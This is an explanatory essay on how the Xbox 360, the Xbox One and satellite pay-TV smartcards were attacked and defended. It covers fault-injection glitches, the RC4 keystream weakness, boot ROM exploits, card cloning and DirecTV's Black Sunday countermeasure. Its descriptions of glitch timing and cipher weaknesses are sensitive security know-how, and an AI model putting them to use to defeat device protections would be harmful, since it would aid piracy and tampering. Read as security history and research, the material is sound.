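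In 2009 hackers found another way back to the faulty kernel. The loader has a factory mode that skips the check tying the software to one console. This mode had been harmless because it ignored all updates and ran only the original kernel, which lacked the bug. Then Microsoft changed the loader so that the mode applied updates, including the faulty ones. According to Free60's *The JTAG / SMC Hack*, this let a console start the faulty kernel no matter how many update fuses it had burned.

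The factory mode could not run games, so the attackers needed a substitute for *King Kong* and used two other chips to write to memory. The system controller, which handles power and fans, could start a transfer but not choose its destination. The graphics chip's debugging port could set the destination, but the console closed the port before the kernel was running. So the attackers set the destination through the port before it closed and had the controller start the transfer later.

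The hackers also needed versions of the CD loader that they couldn't decrypt. They took an older version, guessed what Microsoft had changed, and compared the result's hash with the one stored in CB. When the hashes matched, they knew they had reconstructed the loader exactly. The finished hack started unsigned programs in under five seconds. Microsoft's summer 2009 update blocked it.

### GliGli's attack

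DeBusschere and McCambridge count three years without a major exploit after the timing attack, so they seem to treat the 2009 hack as minor. Most hackers thought a glitch attack would be too difficult or expensive. GliGli tried one because he had little left to try in software. Microsoft had fixed the known hypervisor bug, and the hypervisor was small enough for others to have searched it thoroughly.

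On the original, larger model (the "fat" Xbox 360), the target was CB's check of CD. Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, GliGli's own account, describes the attack in these steps:

1. The owner writes an altered CD to the flash memory and leaves the signed CB in place.
2. A small add-on chip watches the status signal, a diagnostic output on which the processor reports each stage of starting up.
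3. Shortly before the hash comparison, the add-on chip activates a line that slows the processor 128-fold.
4. When the status signal shows that the comparison has begun, the chip starts counting. At a preset moment, often about 62% of the way through this stage, it sends a 100-nanosecond pulse on the reset line.
5. The chip restores the normal speed. If the glitch worked, CB has found no difference between the hashes and runs the altered CD.

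The slowdown lengthened each of the processor's clock cycles to about the length of the pulse. GliGli measured the speed at a test point that runs at 200 MHz when the processor runs at its usual 3.2 GHz, a ratio of one to sixteen. The test point ran at 66.6 MHz during normal start-up and at 520 kHz with the slowdown. If that ratio holds at these speeds, the processor slowed from about 1.07 GHz to 8.3 MHz, and each cycle lengthened from just under 1 nanosecond to 120. The 100-nanosecond pulse therefore lasted less than one cycle, instead of the more than one hundred it would have covered at the normal start-up speed.

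GliGli found the right moment by sending pulses at random times during the comparison, then narrowing the range around those that worked. The success rate formed a bell-shaped curve, so the average timing of a few dozen successes was the best one to use.

*Xbox 360 security in details*, a later investigation by Positive Labs, reports experiments in which the pulse could not alter the instruction that tests the result of the hash comparison or the branch after it. It could corrupt arithmetic instructions, including one that copies a value from one register to another. The comparison routine returns zero when two hashes match. If the pulse hits while the processor is copying the routine's result, the copy comes out as zero, so the test and the branch run correctly but treat the hashes as matching.

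### Why unlimited retries mattered

GliGli's glitch worked in about 25% of tries. If each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − 0.75ⁿ

Five tries therefore succeed 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of the time, and ten tries 94%. On average the attack needs four.

An unmodified Xbox 360 restarts itself five times after a failed start and then stops with red warning lights. With this limit, almost one start in four would have ended in an error, and the owner would have had to restart the console by hand. GliGli removed the limit by changing the system controller's software, which Microsoft had encrypted but not signed. Most fat consoles then started within 30 seconds. Unlimited retries also make a much less reliable glitch usable. A glitch with a 5% chance per try succeeds within five tries only 23% of the time, but within fifty tries 92% of the time.

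The five-try limit added little security, since an attacker could get five more tries by switching the console off and on again. Microsoft could have made the console disable itself permanently after repeated failures, but then a faulty power supply might have permanently disabled an honest customer's console.

### The slim model and its encryption

In June 2010 Microsoft released a smaller model, the "slim". Its CB had two parts, CB_A and CB_B, and GliGli attacked CB_A's check of CB_B. GliGli could not find the line that slowed the processor, so sent commands to the chip that generated the processor's clock signal. This slowed the processor only about threefold. By the same estimate as before, even a shorter pulse of 20 nanoseconds covered about seven cycles, which made the glitch harder to aim.

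Encryption was a further problem, because the slim decrypted CB_B with a key derived from the console's unique key, which the attacker didn't have. But Microsoft had again used RC4, the cipher whose properties had undermined the first Xbox. RC4 uses the key to generate a stream of unpredictable bits, called the keystream, and combines it with the data using XOR. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same, so applying the same keystream again restores the data.

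Anyone who knows both the original data and its encrypted form can therefore work out the keystream without the key. Suppose four bits of a program are 0101 and their encrypted form is 1100. Then:

keystream = 0101 XOR 1100 = 1001

To replace the four bits with 0011, the attacker writes this to the flash memory:

1001 XOR 0011 = 1010

The console applies its keystream to 1010 and gets 0011, as the attacker intended.

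GliGli's group had decrypted versions of CB from fat consoles and guessed that CB_B would begin with the same few bytes. The guess was right, and it gave them enough of the keystream to encrypt a tiny program that read out the console's key. With the key, they could decrypt the rest of CB_B. The encryption relied on a hash check in CB_A to detect changes. That check would normally have rejected the altered code, but the glitch defeated it.

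CB_A did not check the fuses that revoke old versions, so a console would always accept an old CB_A. GliGli therefore called the hack unpatchable.

### Microsoft's countermeasures

Microsoft tried anyway, with changes to both the software and the hardware. The table follows the accounts of Harrison and colleagues and Positive Labs.

| Microsoft's change | The attackers' reply |
|---|---|
| Added random delays and repeated checks to the loader | Went back to an older loader through the factory mode and the RC4 weakness |
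| Split CB in two on fat consoles as well | Used the slim's method, with its weaker slowdown |
| Removed the status signal's wires from the circuit board | Sold a plastic clip whose sprung pins touched the processor's own contacts |
| Moved the clock generator into another chip | Sent the commands to the other chip and added a clock to the modchips |
| Disabled the status signal inside the processor, and probably filtered the reset line | None known |

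Harrison and colleagues report that the random delays and repeated checks stopped the glitch, but the defence failed because the console would still run software without them. Removing the wires and moving the clock generator only made the signals harder to reach. Giller thinks defensive programming just delays glitching attacks, and recommends chips that can detect a glitch or have two cores check each other's results.

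Only the last motherboard revision, Winchester, ended the attack, and it did not protect consoles that Microsoft had already sold. The idea that Winchester filters the reset line is speculation, but Positive Labs gives it some support. It calls all Winchester consoles immune and says that the retail versions also have the status and slowdown lines disabled. If consoles with working lines are immune too, the processor itself has probably changed. The revision also ended attacks on the disc drive, because hackers had come to rely on the reset glitch to extract the drive's key from the processor.

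### Glitching without a modchip

For almost six years the weaker slowdown was the usual method, and owners often waited several minutes for a successful start. One reason, which Positive Labs later measured, was that the clock fluctuated slightly after the change of speed, even under identical conditions, and this spoiled the timing of the pulse.

One hacker had already helped to bring back the 128-fold slowdown on fat consoles. In or after 2021, someone posted detailed circuit diagrams of the slim online, and another hacker noticed that the slim had a slowdown line after all, though the board had no convenient contact for it. Using this line slowed the processor 640-fold, and slims now started immediately.

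With so much time available, the system controller might be able to replace the modchip, since every Xbox 360 has one, it connects to the reset line, and anyone can change its unsigned software. But the controller runs at 48 MHz and needs at least four cycles to send a pulse, so its shortest pulse is about 83 nanoseconds. This version of the attack therefore combines the slowdown line with a slower but stable clock source, which should give a slowdown of about 2,500-fold on late slims. On fat consoles, it also runs the controller at twice its normal speed to shorten the pulse.

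Long waits made the controller restart itself, so the method, called RGH3, also shortens the hash check. It first loads a program with just 144 bytes of code, which is quick to hash, and that program loads the larger one. RGH3 needs some soldering but no modchip. It starts most slims instantly and fat consoles within a few seconds, though it mostly fails on two early fat revisions and does not work on Winchester. After ten years of work by hobbyists, breaking another console took only a few wires, even though the hardware had not changed.

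### A software attack after nineteen years

In 2025 a security engineer released Bad Update, an exploit that takes over the hypervisor without opening the console. The engineer had searched the hypervisor for bugs about fifteen years earlier and found nothing useful. The engineer's account, icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, calls the hypervisor one of the most secure pieces of code Microsoft has written and suggests that a compiler caused the King Kong bug.

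Bad Update exploits the memory that the processor encrypts but does not hash. The processor mixes a number from 0 to 1,023 into the encryption of each block of memory, so that the same data looks different each time. Games can make the console encrypt arbitrary data. An attacker can therefore record the encrypted form of malicious data, wait until the same number comes up, and copy the recording into memory. The copied data then decrypts correctly, and without a hash the processor can't detect the change.

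The engineer still needed a case in which the hypervisor relied on such memory, and found one in a small program, signed by Microsoft, that updates the loader. The program decompresses data in a working area of two 32-kilobyte blocks and a short list of settings. Microsoft had put this area in memory without hashes because it was slightly too big for a single section of hashed memory, which holds 64 kilobytes. The engineer changed one address in the settings at the right moment, which made the hypervisor write the decompressed data over part of its own code. After some further steps, the hypervisor stopped checking signatures.

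Bad Update starts from an altered saved game for *Tony Hawk's American Wasteland*. It took two and a half months to develop, succeeds about 35% of the time, can take up to 30 minutes, and has to be repeated whenever the console is switched on. Its developer recommends the reset glitch for everyday use. The hypervisor lasted so long partly because it was well made, but also because most people who wanted to run their own programs had been able to glitch their consoles since 2011 and had little reason to look for another bug. Bad Update worked on the latest system software and needs no glitch, so the changes to the Winchester hardware should offer no protection against it.

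## Why did the Xbox One last twelve years, and how was it broken?

Microsoft released the Xbox One on 22 November 2013, and nobody publicly took control of its boot ROM until March 2026. The Xbox 360 had lasted less than half as long before the reset glitch broke it. The researcher who broke the Xbox One had never glitched a device before and needed only about two years. The console may therefore have lasted as much because of who was trying to break it as because of its design.

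### What Microsoft set out to protect

Tony Chen, who had worked on preventing piracy and cheating since 2011 (Microsoft, *Tony Chen*), explained the design publicly in 2019. Because the owner controls every exposed pin, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD built a custom chip and trusted nothing outside it, aiming to make an attack cost more than the $600 target. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) lists the flash memory, the hard drive and even the working memory as sources of untrustworthy data. According to 3mdeb, the chip decrypts a game, then re-encrypts it with a different key before putting it in working memory.

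The Xbox One's security design did not aim to stop attacks inside the chip. Chen accepted that some invasive methods would defeat almost any protection, but considered them uneconomic on a chip with 28-nanometre features.

A small, separate security processor inside the chip starts before the main one. It runs the boot ROM, decrypts and checks the next programs, and only then lets the main processor start. All consoles share a key that protects the first program after the boot ROM. Only the boot ROM can read this key, and the security processor hides it before the first program starts. Later programs get only the keys they need.

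The keys also change with each version of the system software. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains that an attacker who breaks one version can't use it to decrypt or run later updates and games. This was a big improvement on the Xbox 360, whose owners kept finding ways to reinstall the same faulty hypervisor. Microsoft could now replace everything except the boot ROM.

### A partial break in 2024

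Attackers did get into the replaceable software. The Xbox One runs apps and games in separate virtual machines, simulated computers that isolate programs from each other and from the host system. In July 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an exploit that took over the kernel of the app virtual machine on both the Xbox One and the newer Series X and S. De Meo, in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, explains that this was not a jailbreak, because owners could already control the same virtual machine in an official developer mode. Microsoft fixed the bug and withdrew the app that the exploit relied on.

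In a second attack that month, researchers used an altered saved game for *Warhammer: Vermintide 2* to run their own scripts inside the game, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024). The scripts made the console open other games, and the researchers copied out the decrypted files. An update stopped this, apparently by allowing only one game to be open at a time. The researchers then closed *Vermintide 2*'s files while the game was running, which let them open another game.

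One of Collateral Damage's developers said in crtasm's Hacker News thread, *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, that it was not a proper hack because the host system had not been compromised. The developer had not, however, expected anyone to get at decrypted games. The Xbox One's games therefore stayed secret for about ten years and eight months, while Microsoft kept control of the boot chain for over twelve years.

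### How the boot ROM resisted glitches

The boot ROM has only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, and nobody has publicly reported a software bug in it. That left attackers with glitching, which Microsoft knew well from the Xbox 360. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a secondary account of the 2026 talk, reports that the Xbox One had no reset pin an attacker could use and no way to slow the clock. Fuses disabled the status signal that GliGli's add-on chip had used to time its attack on the Xbox 360, and the debugging ports were closed too.

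Random delays made timing harder still. The boot ROM executes about 300,000 instructions, and nearly half of them do nothing. They form 37 pauses of random length, averaging about 4,000 instructions each. An attacker who counts from power-on has to guess the combined length of all the pauses before the target, and that total changes at every start.

Memory isolation limits the damage if a glitch succeeds anyway. A circuit called the memory protection unit divides the security processor's memory into twelve regions and controls which ones each piece of code can use. If an attacker takes over the code that reads the flash memory, that code still can't access the rest of the security processor.

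The next program also needs two valid signatures, made with different mathematical schemes. A mistake like Sony's, which exposed the private key for one scheme, would not be enough to forge both signatures. The boot ROM passes through 13 checkpoints that keep a running hash of its progress and stop the console if a step is missing. Error-correcting codes catch instructions that the processor misreads.

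The chip also had monitors to detect sudden drops in voltage, but Microsoft apparently did not enable them until late 2014, after it had sold the first consoles.

### The Bliss attack

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, presented his attack, called Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in March 2026. When he began in early 2024, he could not tell what the boot ROM was doing at a given moment, so he recorded the chip's power consumption. The recordings showed a rough outline of the program, including the random pauses.

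Gaasedelen's first useful glitch restored the missing status signal. Early in its run, the boot ROM checks fuses that determine whether it sends out status codes. He cut the voltage for 100 to 200 nanoseconds around that check, and after hundreds of restarts the processor skipped it and began sending the codes. He could then see how far the boot ROM got each time and how his other glitches affected it.

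He then attacked the routine that copies the next program's header, its opening block of data, from flash memory. He could write anything in the header because the boot ROM copies it before checking any signature. The routine saves the contents of several registers, uses those registers to carry the data, and then restores the saved contents, including the address of the code that the processor should run next. A glitch during the restoration left Gaasedelen's data in the registers, so the processor jumped to an address he had chosen.

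This gave him control only of the isolated code that reads the flash memory, so Bliss adds an earlier glitch during the same boot. The earlier glitch hits the loop that sets up the twelve memory regions, and the processor leaves the loop without turning on the memory protection unit. When the later glitch succeeds, the processor can run the header as a program. That program alters the saved registers of the boot ROM's privileged code and takes over the whole security processor.

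The earlier glitch needed a precise timing signal. The digital signals Gaasedelen had tried varied by up to a millisecond, 5,000 times the length of a 200-nanosecond pulse. He found a better signal in the tiny voltage dips that occur when the chip reads certain fuses before the boot ROM starts. Counting from these dips, he could time the glitch to within 175 nanoseconds. This suggests that few, if any, of the random pauses come before the loop, because the dips would have been much less useful if Microsoft had put a long pause there.

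Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* explains that Bliss takes control before the boot ROM derives any keys or checks any signatures, so it never has to defeat the double signatures. GliGli's glitch, by contrast, made a hash check give the wrong answer. Bliss let Gaasedelen decrypt all the later boot programs and run unsigned software at every level, and no update can repair the consoles.

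### What odds of 1 in 10,000 mean in hours

Each glitch succeeds about 1% of the time, according to Semiconductor Engineering. If the two are independent, the chance that both succeed in one start is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, so getting both glitches to work takes 10,000 tries on average. If the console kept the result of the first glitch while the attacker worked on the second, the average would be about 200 tries, 100 for each. The chance of at least one success in n tries is now 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which reaches 95% after about 30,000 tries. How long that takes depends on the restart time, for which the table shows three assumed values.

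| Assumed time per restart | Average time to success | Time for a 95% chance | Time for a million restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes | 50 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1 second | 2.8 hours | 8.3 hours | 12 days |
| 5 seconds | 14 hours | 42 hours | 58 days |

The CyberSec Guru reports that the attack succeeded within one to 30 minutes in the laboratory. That fits the top row, where the chance of success within half an hour is 83%. The fast restarts in that row are plausible because the attacker only needs to run the start of the boot ROM, not the whole console. If each restart took a second or more, the reported times would require much better odds than 1 in 10,000 per attempt.

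Finding the right settings took far longer. Semiconductor Engineering describes campaigns of roughly 100,000 to millions of restarts, partly because disabling the memory protection unit changed the settings the second glitch needed, so Gaasedelen had to search for them again. The search wore out several of the consoles' flash chips.

Anyone repeating the attack can skip most of this work. The CyberSec Guru expects a cheap microcontroller and some soldering to be enough, and thinks refinement could cut the wait to seconds. TechSpot mentions speculation about a modchip. A long wait would be a nuisance for owners who want to run unsigned programs, because they have to repeat the glitches at every start, but someone who only wants to decrypt the system software needs to succeed just once.

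### The later consoles

According to KitGuru, Gaasedelen said that Bliss applies only to the original 2013 model. Identical-looking consoles made after late 2014 may already be safer, if they shipped with the voltage monitors enabled. The Xbox One S, One X and Series consoles also split the security processor's work between two cores, one of which handles resets. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the logic that reads the monitors, but he had no plans to try.

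No one seems to have gone on to publicly break the later consoles' boot ROMs. In October 2026, when the PlayStation 5 jailbreaks were spreading, Barr (2026) wrote in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* that hackers were not attacking the Series X and S in the same way, "at least not yet".

In a survey published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Harrison and colleagues wrote that the latest consoles with strong, properly implemented security had no known modchip vulnerabilities. Bliss has made that finding out of date. It is still a research attack, but it exploits the kind of weakness that a modchip could use. Harrison and colleagues advise designers to add random delays, avoid giving attackers timing signals and, where they can influence the chip's design, filter its power supply internally. The 2013 console had plenty of random delays and no working status signal,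 but these were not enough because an attacker could still disturb its power supply.

### Better engineering or too little incentive?

*The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post, argues that Microsoft's best defence was a console "nobody cared enough to spend months on". Most of its games were also available on PCs, often in better quality, so pirates had an easier target. Developer mode let hobbyists run their own programs and emulators without breaking the console's security, much as Linux had on the PlayStation 3. A Hacker News commenter recalls a Microsoft developer describing this as a deliberate deterrent to hacking, but that is hearsay.

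In another Hacker News discussion, a commenter replies that the people who broke the Xbox 360 really wanted to break its successor too and "were just outgunned". Neither side says how many attempts failed.

The 2024 attacks are better evidence that the Xbox One's engineering protected it. Attackers got a working kernel exploit, but they did not compromise the host system and still could not run copied games. The PlayStation 4 went on sale a week before the Xbox One, and hackers had Linux running on it by December 2015. Chen's 2019 claim that nobody had cracked either console for piracy or cheating therefore seems too generous to Sony. The comparison between the consoles is imperfect, though, because hackers may have been more interested in breaking into the PlayStation.

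*In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod* (Barr, 2026) makes a similar argument about incentive for the current generation. Barr says more modders targeted the PlayStation 5 after Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. Microsoft, meanwhile, was letting players create digital licences from their discs. This may explain some of the modders' enthusiasm in autumn 2026, but the first public kernel attack on the PlayStation 5 came in 2022, and Barr quotes no hackers who give Sony's plan as their reason.

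Gaasedelen's work is the strongest evidence that incentive mattered. He started more than ten years after the console's launch, and he was interested in repairing consoles and preserving games, not in piracy. Glitching was already well known at launch, and Microsoft evidently took it seriously enough to enable the voltage monitors about a year later. A well-funded team that started in 2014 could probably have broken the console years earlier.

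Such a team would have lacked some of Gaasedelen's advantages. He used AI extensively to write software models of the boot ROM and the chips around it, which let him rehearse attacks without large amounts of test equipment. He could also draw on Chen's 2019 talk. Even so, his two years of work are a better indication of how long the design would hold against a determined attacker than the console's twelve-year survival. The console lasted that long because good engineering ruled out the easy attacks and, for a decade, few people had reason to attempt a difficult one.

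## How did satellite pay-TV cards fare against organised piracy?

Pay-TV cards had many serious attackers from the start, because viewers would pay for forgeries, whereas the Xbox One had few for most of its life. Sullivan (2002), in *Where piracy and profits converge*, gives an estimate that a new break was worth up to $5 million to the pirates who had it. But broadcasters, unlike console makers, could respond by sending every customer a new card.

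### How a subscription card works

A satellite sends the same signal to everyone within range, so a pay-TV company scrambles the picture and supplies receivers that can restore it. The secret keys are in a smartcard that plugs into the receiver. Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), another chapter of *Security Engineering*, explains that this design kept the expensive video circuits in a receiver that could last for years, while the card was cheap enough to replace.

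British Sky Broadcasting (BSkyB) protected its analogue channels with a system called VideoCrypt. Markus Kuhn, then a student in Germany, helped to break it and wrote down how it worked. As Kuhn (1996), in *Some technical details about Videocrypt*, explains, the system cut each line of the picture at one of 256 points and swapped the two pieces. A line of ten dots, 0123456789, might go out as 4567890123. About every 2.5 seconds the receiver passed the card a 32-byte message from the broadcast, and the card computed a 60-bit number called the control word:

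control word = F(K, message)

Each card stored a secret formula, F, and a secret key, K. The receiver used the control word to work out where the cuts were for the next 2.5 seconds. Anyone could pick up the messages, so only F and K kept non-subscribers out. Both were the same in every BSkyB card.

The broadcast also carried commands to individual cards. Entitlement control messages yield control words, while entitlement management messages change what a subscriber may watch. VideoCrypt used the same 32 bytes for both purposes and added a short signature so that outsiders couldn't forge commands.

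Broadcasters could send only about ten messages a second to the cards, so sending a separate permission to each of five million subscribers would take nearly six days. They therefore mostly let a card keep working until it received an order to stop. A customer who could block that order could cancel the subscription and keep watching.

Owners could block a broadcaster's order to deactivate their card without breaking the card itself. Early cards needed a higher voltage from the receiver to change their memory, and *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn) reports that owners covered the contact with tape. Later cards generated the voltage themselves. *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1997) describes another trick, the "Kentucky Fried Chip", in which the owner replaced a chip in the receiver with one that filtered out the order.

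The company couldn't see any of this, because a satellite receiver can't send anything back to the satellite. DirecTV's US receivers reported over a phone line, but pirates unplugged it, according to a 2001 account quoted in Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack*. Anderson describes a cable company that identified pirates' customers by advertising a free T-shirt and hiding the phone number from legitimate viewers, so everyone who rang was watching illegally.

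### BSkyB's cards

In early 1993 someone obtained the secrets of BSkyB's series 07 card and of several other VideoCrypt broadcasters' cards, most of which used the same formula with different keys. Kuhn did not know whether an employee of the manufacturer had leaked them or a pirate had read them out of a chip. Pirates then sold clone cards, small circuit boards with a cheap processor that computed the control words and ignored all commands. Kuhn wrote a program called Season7 that made a PC do the same. He wanted to watch the seventh season of *Star Trek*, and gave the first version to about ten people in April 1994, according to his *TV-Crypt Terminology and Introductory Literature* (Kuhn 1999).

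BSkyB distributed series 09 cards in spring 1994 and switched to a new formula on 18 May, which stopped all the clones from working. A month counter in the broadcast jumped from May to August that day, so BSkyB may have brought the switch forward. By early July, hobbyists had a program that could send genuine 09 cards false orders to activate channels. Clones took longer to return, but they were back by 1995.

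| Card | New formula switched on | Known break | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07 | By early 1993 | Early 1993 | Unknown: a leak, or reading the chip's memory |
| 09 | 18 May 1994 | July 1994, with clones by 1995 | False activation orders, then clones |
| 10 | 31 October 1995 | Date unknown, never published | Two pirates reconstructed the formula |
| 11 | Between 1995 and 2000 | By March 2000, never published | Unknown |
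| 12 | By March 2000 | By March 2000, never published | Unknown |

Between card changes, BSkyB attacked the clones over the air. The 09 card could run programs of up to 16 bytes sent in the broadcast. These jumped into obscure parts of the card's own code, and the result could affect the control word. A clone without exactly the same code got the wrong result, and its owner saw a scrambled picture. Anderson considers this one of the broadcasters' more effective tricks, but Kuhn, in *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, says such surprises helped for only a few days. Even so, BSkyB could send another program at almost no cost, while the pirates had to update all their customers' cards. The trade continued, and Anderson reports that pirate cards were costing BSkyB 5% of its revenue by mid-1995. Most of them came by post from Dublin, where they were not yet illegal.

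Some pirates extracted secrets by glitching, which means disrupting a card with a pulse on its clock or power line. Anderson and Kuhn credit pay-TV hackers with a glitch attack on the short loop of code that a card uses to send an answer. The loop sends one byte, reduces a counter by one and stops when the counter reaches zero. If a pulse disrupts the countdown or the test for zero, the card goes on to send the rest of its memory, which may include the keys. The 07 card leaked some data even without a glitch. It sent as many bytes as the card reader requested, up to 256, and the extra bytes seem to have come from its working memory.

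The series 10 card had a second, custom-made chip beside its processor, so that copying the software would no longer be enough to clone the card. Kuhn (2000), in *Frequently Answered Questions (FAQ) about Season7*, reports that two commercial pirates, one in Ireland and one in Germany, independently reconstructed the chip's formula. They didn't publish it, and the hobbyists' free programs never worked again. Another pirate device didn't need the formula because it connected a different processor to the custom chip of a genuine card. Each device used up a real card, which raised the cost of making more.

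The pirates' replacement processor was the Dallas DS5002FP, which a European signals security agency had described as the most secure on general sale. The pirates presumably chose it to hide their own software from rivals. The chip kept its program in ordinary memory outside the package, encrypted with a key that never left the chip. Kuhn broke this protection too, without searching for the key.

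He fed the chip guesses at encrypted instructions and watched its output, looking for an instruction that outputs the byte after it. The chip encrypted each byte separately, so the first two bytes of an instruction had only 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible encrypted forms. At over 300 tries a second, testing them all took less than four minutes. Once he had found the instruction, he tried all 256 values of the next byte to learn how the chip encrypted data at that address. Each further address took fewer tries. Soon he could write a short encrypted program that made the chip output everything in its memory. He developed the attack in less than three months, with about $300 worth of parts and a PC.

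In what Anderson thinks may have been the most powerful amateur attack, someone bought a second-hand PC, recovered the deleted files on its disk and found a pay-TV company's complete subscriber management system, including the master keys. As with Sony's signing key, no improvement to the device in the customer's home could have prevented this.

### Black Sunday

DirecTV's pirates mostly altered genuine cards instead of making clones. Its second generation of cards, the H series, came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards*, from January 2001, describes four years of electronic warfare over these cards, so pirates must have broken them within months of their release. Anyone with a card writer could change an H card's memory to unlock every channel. Dealers in Canada could legally sell the equipment because DirecTV had no licence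 to operate there, and altered cards sold for several hundred dollars.

DirecTV could also write to the cards through its broadcast. It sent out a program that searched for altered code and disabled any card that contained it, typically by trapping the card in an endless loop at startup. Pirates responded with "unloopers", devices that briefly lowered the card's supply voltage, making the processor exit the loop, much as GliGli's pulse later made the Xbox 360 accept a wrong hash. The pirate could then rewrite the card.

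Pirates next found a way to stop the broadcast from writing to their cards. DirecTV responded by sending a few bytes to every H card and reprogramming the receivers to reject cards that didn't have them. Pirates then had to copy the bytes onto their cards themselves, and according to the account on Coding Horror, they usually updated their software within 10 or 15 minutes. The bytes seemed to do nothing, so accepting them seemed harmless.

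DirecTV sent 63 such updates and stopped in November 2000. By then the pirates had realised that the fragments they had been installing formed a program that DirecTV could use to disable their cards. The Register dates the first update to more than a year before the attack, but Christopher Tarnovsky, the engineer who later took credit for the scheme, described about five dozen parts sent over two months. He may have been counting only the last and busiest phase.

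On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV activated a program that wrote an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that can be written only once. Pirates had used unloopers to get past earlier loops and then erase them, but they couldn't erase this one, and most of the affected cards could no longer be repaired in the usual way. The attack also overwrote the first eight bytes of each card with the words "GAME OVER".

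Nobody published a reliable count of the cards DirecTV's attack destroyed, only estimates. The Register wrote of thousands. Coding Horror gives 100,000 cards, or 98% of the pirates' capacity, but attributes this only to "some". Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* cites a pirate website's figure of 75 to 80% of hacked cards. Sullivan, writing more than a year later, says the attack affected 300,000 pirates. DirecTV gave no number, though its spokesman called the attack its most successful so far.

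Pirates recovered quickly. Some already used a PC to imitate a card, and the attack reportedly did not harm these systems. Later in 2001, Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* found dozens of websites offering repairs. The usual repair placed a PC between the receiver and the damaged card, so that the PC handled the broadcast and masked the broken part of the card's memory. Viewers who had previously needed only a card now needed a dedicated computer, a card programmer and an adapter board. Sullivan's source said most of them were stealing the signal again within months.

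On Black Sunday, DirecTV remotely triggered a form of tamper response that destroyed pirates' equipment, but the pirates still knew how to break an H card. The next generation, the HU card, resisted for longer, but hacked versions were appearing by Black Sunday, about two years after DirecTV introduced the card. In April 2002 DirecTV announced that it would replace all its customers' cards.

### The laboratories and the courts

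Tarnovsky, whose later attack on an Infineon chip cost $200,000, had been a satellite pirate. He went to work for NDS, which made the cards for both BSkyB and DirecTV and belonged to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation. He testified that his first payment was $20,000 in cash hidden in electronic devices, according to Internet News' *Hacker Dishes on News Corp. Pirating* (2008). HarperCollins, News Corporation's publishing house, later paid him. NDS's chief executive said this was to hide Tarnovsky's identity from pirates who might want to kill him, according to Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates’ Booty*.

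Both sides needed people like him, because breaking the newer cards required a laboratory. Kömmerling and Kuhn, in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors*, discuss microscopic needles, laser cutters and focused ion beams, and note that attackers had already used many such methods against pay-TV systems. With an ion beam, an attacker could disconnect most of a card's processor and leave only the counter that steps through memory addresses working. The chip then read out its entire memory in order, and the attacker needed just one needle to record it.

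Pirates could pay someone else to reverse engineer a card. Chris Cary, a British pirate who sold forged Sky cards through a company in Ireland, paid a Canadian firm $105,000 to do it, far less than the $5 million that a new break might bring in. Kuhn concluded that pirates would reverse engineer any security chip within weeks if they expected to make a million dollars from it.

NDS and the broadcasters strengthened the cards and also reduced the number of possible attackers. They put secret encryption circuits into the chips, which an attacker had to reconstruct from thousands of gates. Anderson estimates that only a handful of laboratories could still do this, and the industry gave many of them consulting work or sponsorship. It prosecuted other attackers. Sky placed a spy in Cary's Dublin office and brought a private prosecution against him. After he escaped from an open prison, Sky's detectives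 tracked him to New Zealand.

Rival companies accused NDS of using its expertise against them. In March 2002 the French company Canal Plus sued it for $1.1 billion. Canal Plus claimed that an NDS laboratory in Israel had broken its card, and that NDS had then arranged for the secrets to be posted on a pirate website in March 1999. Canal Plus estimated that nearly three million of four million viewers in Italy were at one point pirates. NDS denied the claims. No court ruled on them, because the case was settled when News Corporation bought the Italian pay-TV business of Canal Plus's parent company.

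EchoStar, DirecTV's main American competitor, did get a verdict. It blamed NDS for a December 2000 internet posting that exposed EchoStar's cards, made by the Swiss company Kudelski, and said it had spent over $94 million replacing them. After a four-week trial in 2008, the jury rejected this claim and found NDS liable only for receiving EchoStar's signal without permission in a single test of a piracy method. The jury set actual damages at $45.69, the price of one smartcard, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*.

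In an appeal over legal fees, *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that NDS had won the case, since EchoStar had been awarded less than $2,000 of a possible $2 billion or nearly that in damages, and ordered EchoStar to pay almost $18 million of NDS's fees. Tarnovsky had told Zetter (2008), in *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All*, that he felt vindicated. In 2012 the BBC made further allegations about NDS and the hacked cards of ONdigital, a failed British competitor of Sky, and NDS rejected these too.

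EchoStar's cards had failed badly enough to need replacing, whoever published their secrets. The verdict leaves open who attacked them, so it is hard to say whether the break was within a pirate's budget or required a corporate laboratory.

### Sharing control words

All VideoCrypt cards decoding the same channel produced the same control words at the same time, so one subscriber could record them and pass them on to people without cards. At 60 bits every 2.5 seconds, the control words for an hour of television took up only about 11 kilobytes. In the 1990s people recorded the scrambled programme on video, downloaded a file of control words and played the tape back through their receiver while a PC supplied the words. Kuhn calls this common practice, but Anderson thinks it was only a minor nuisance because few viewers were willing to buy or build the adapter it required.

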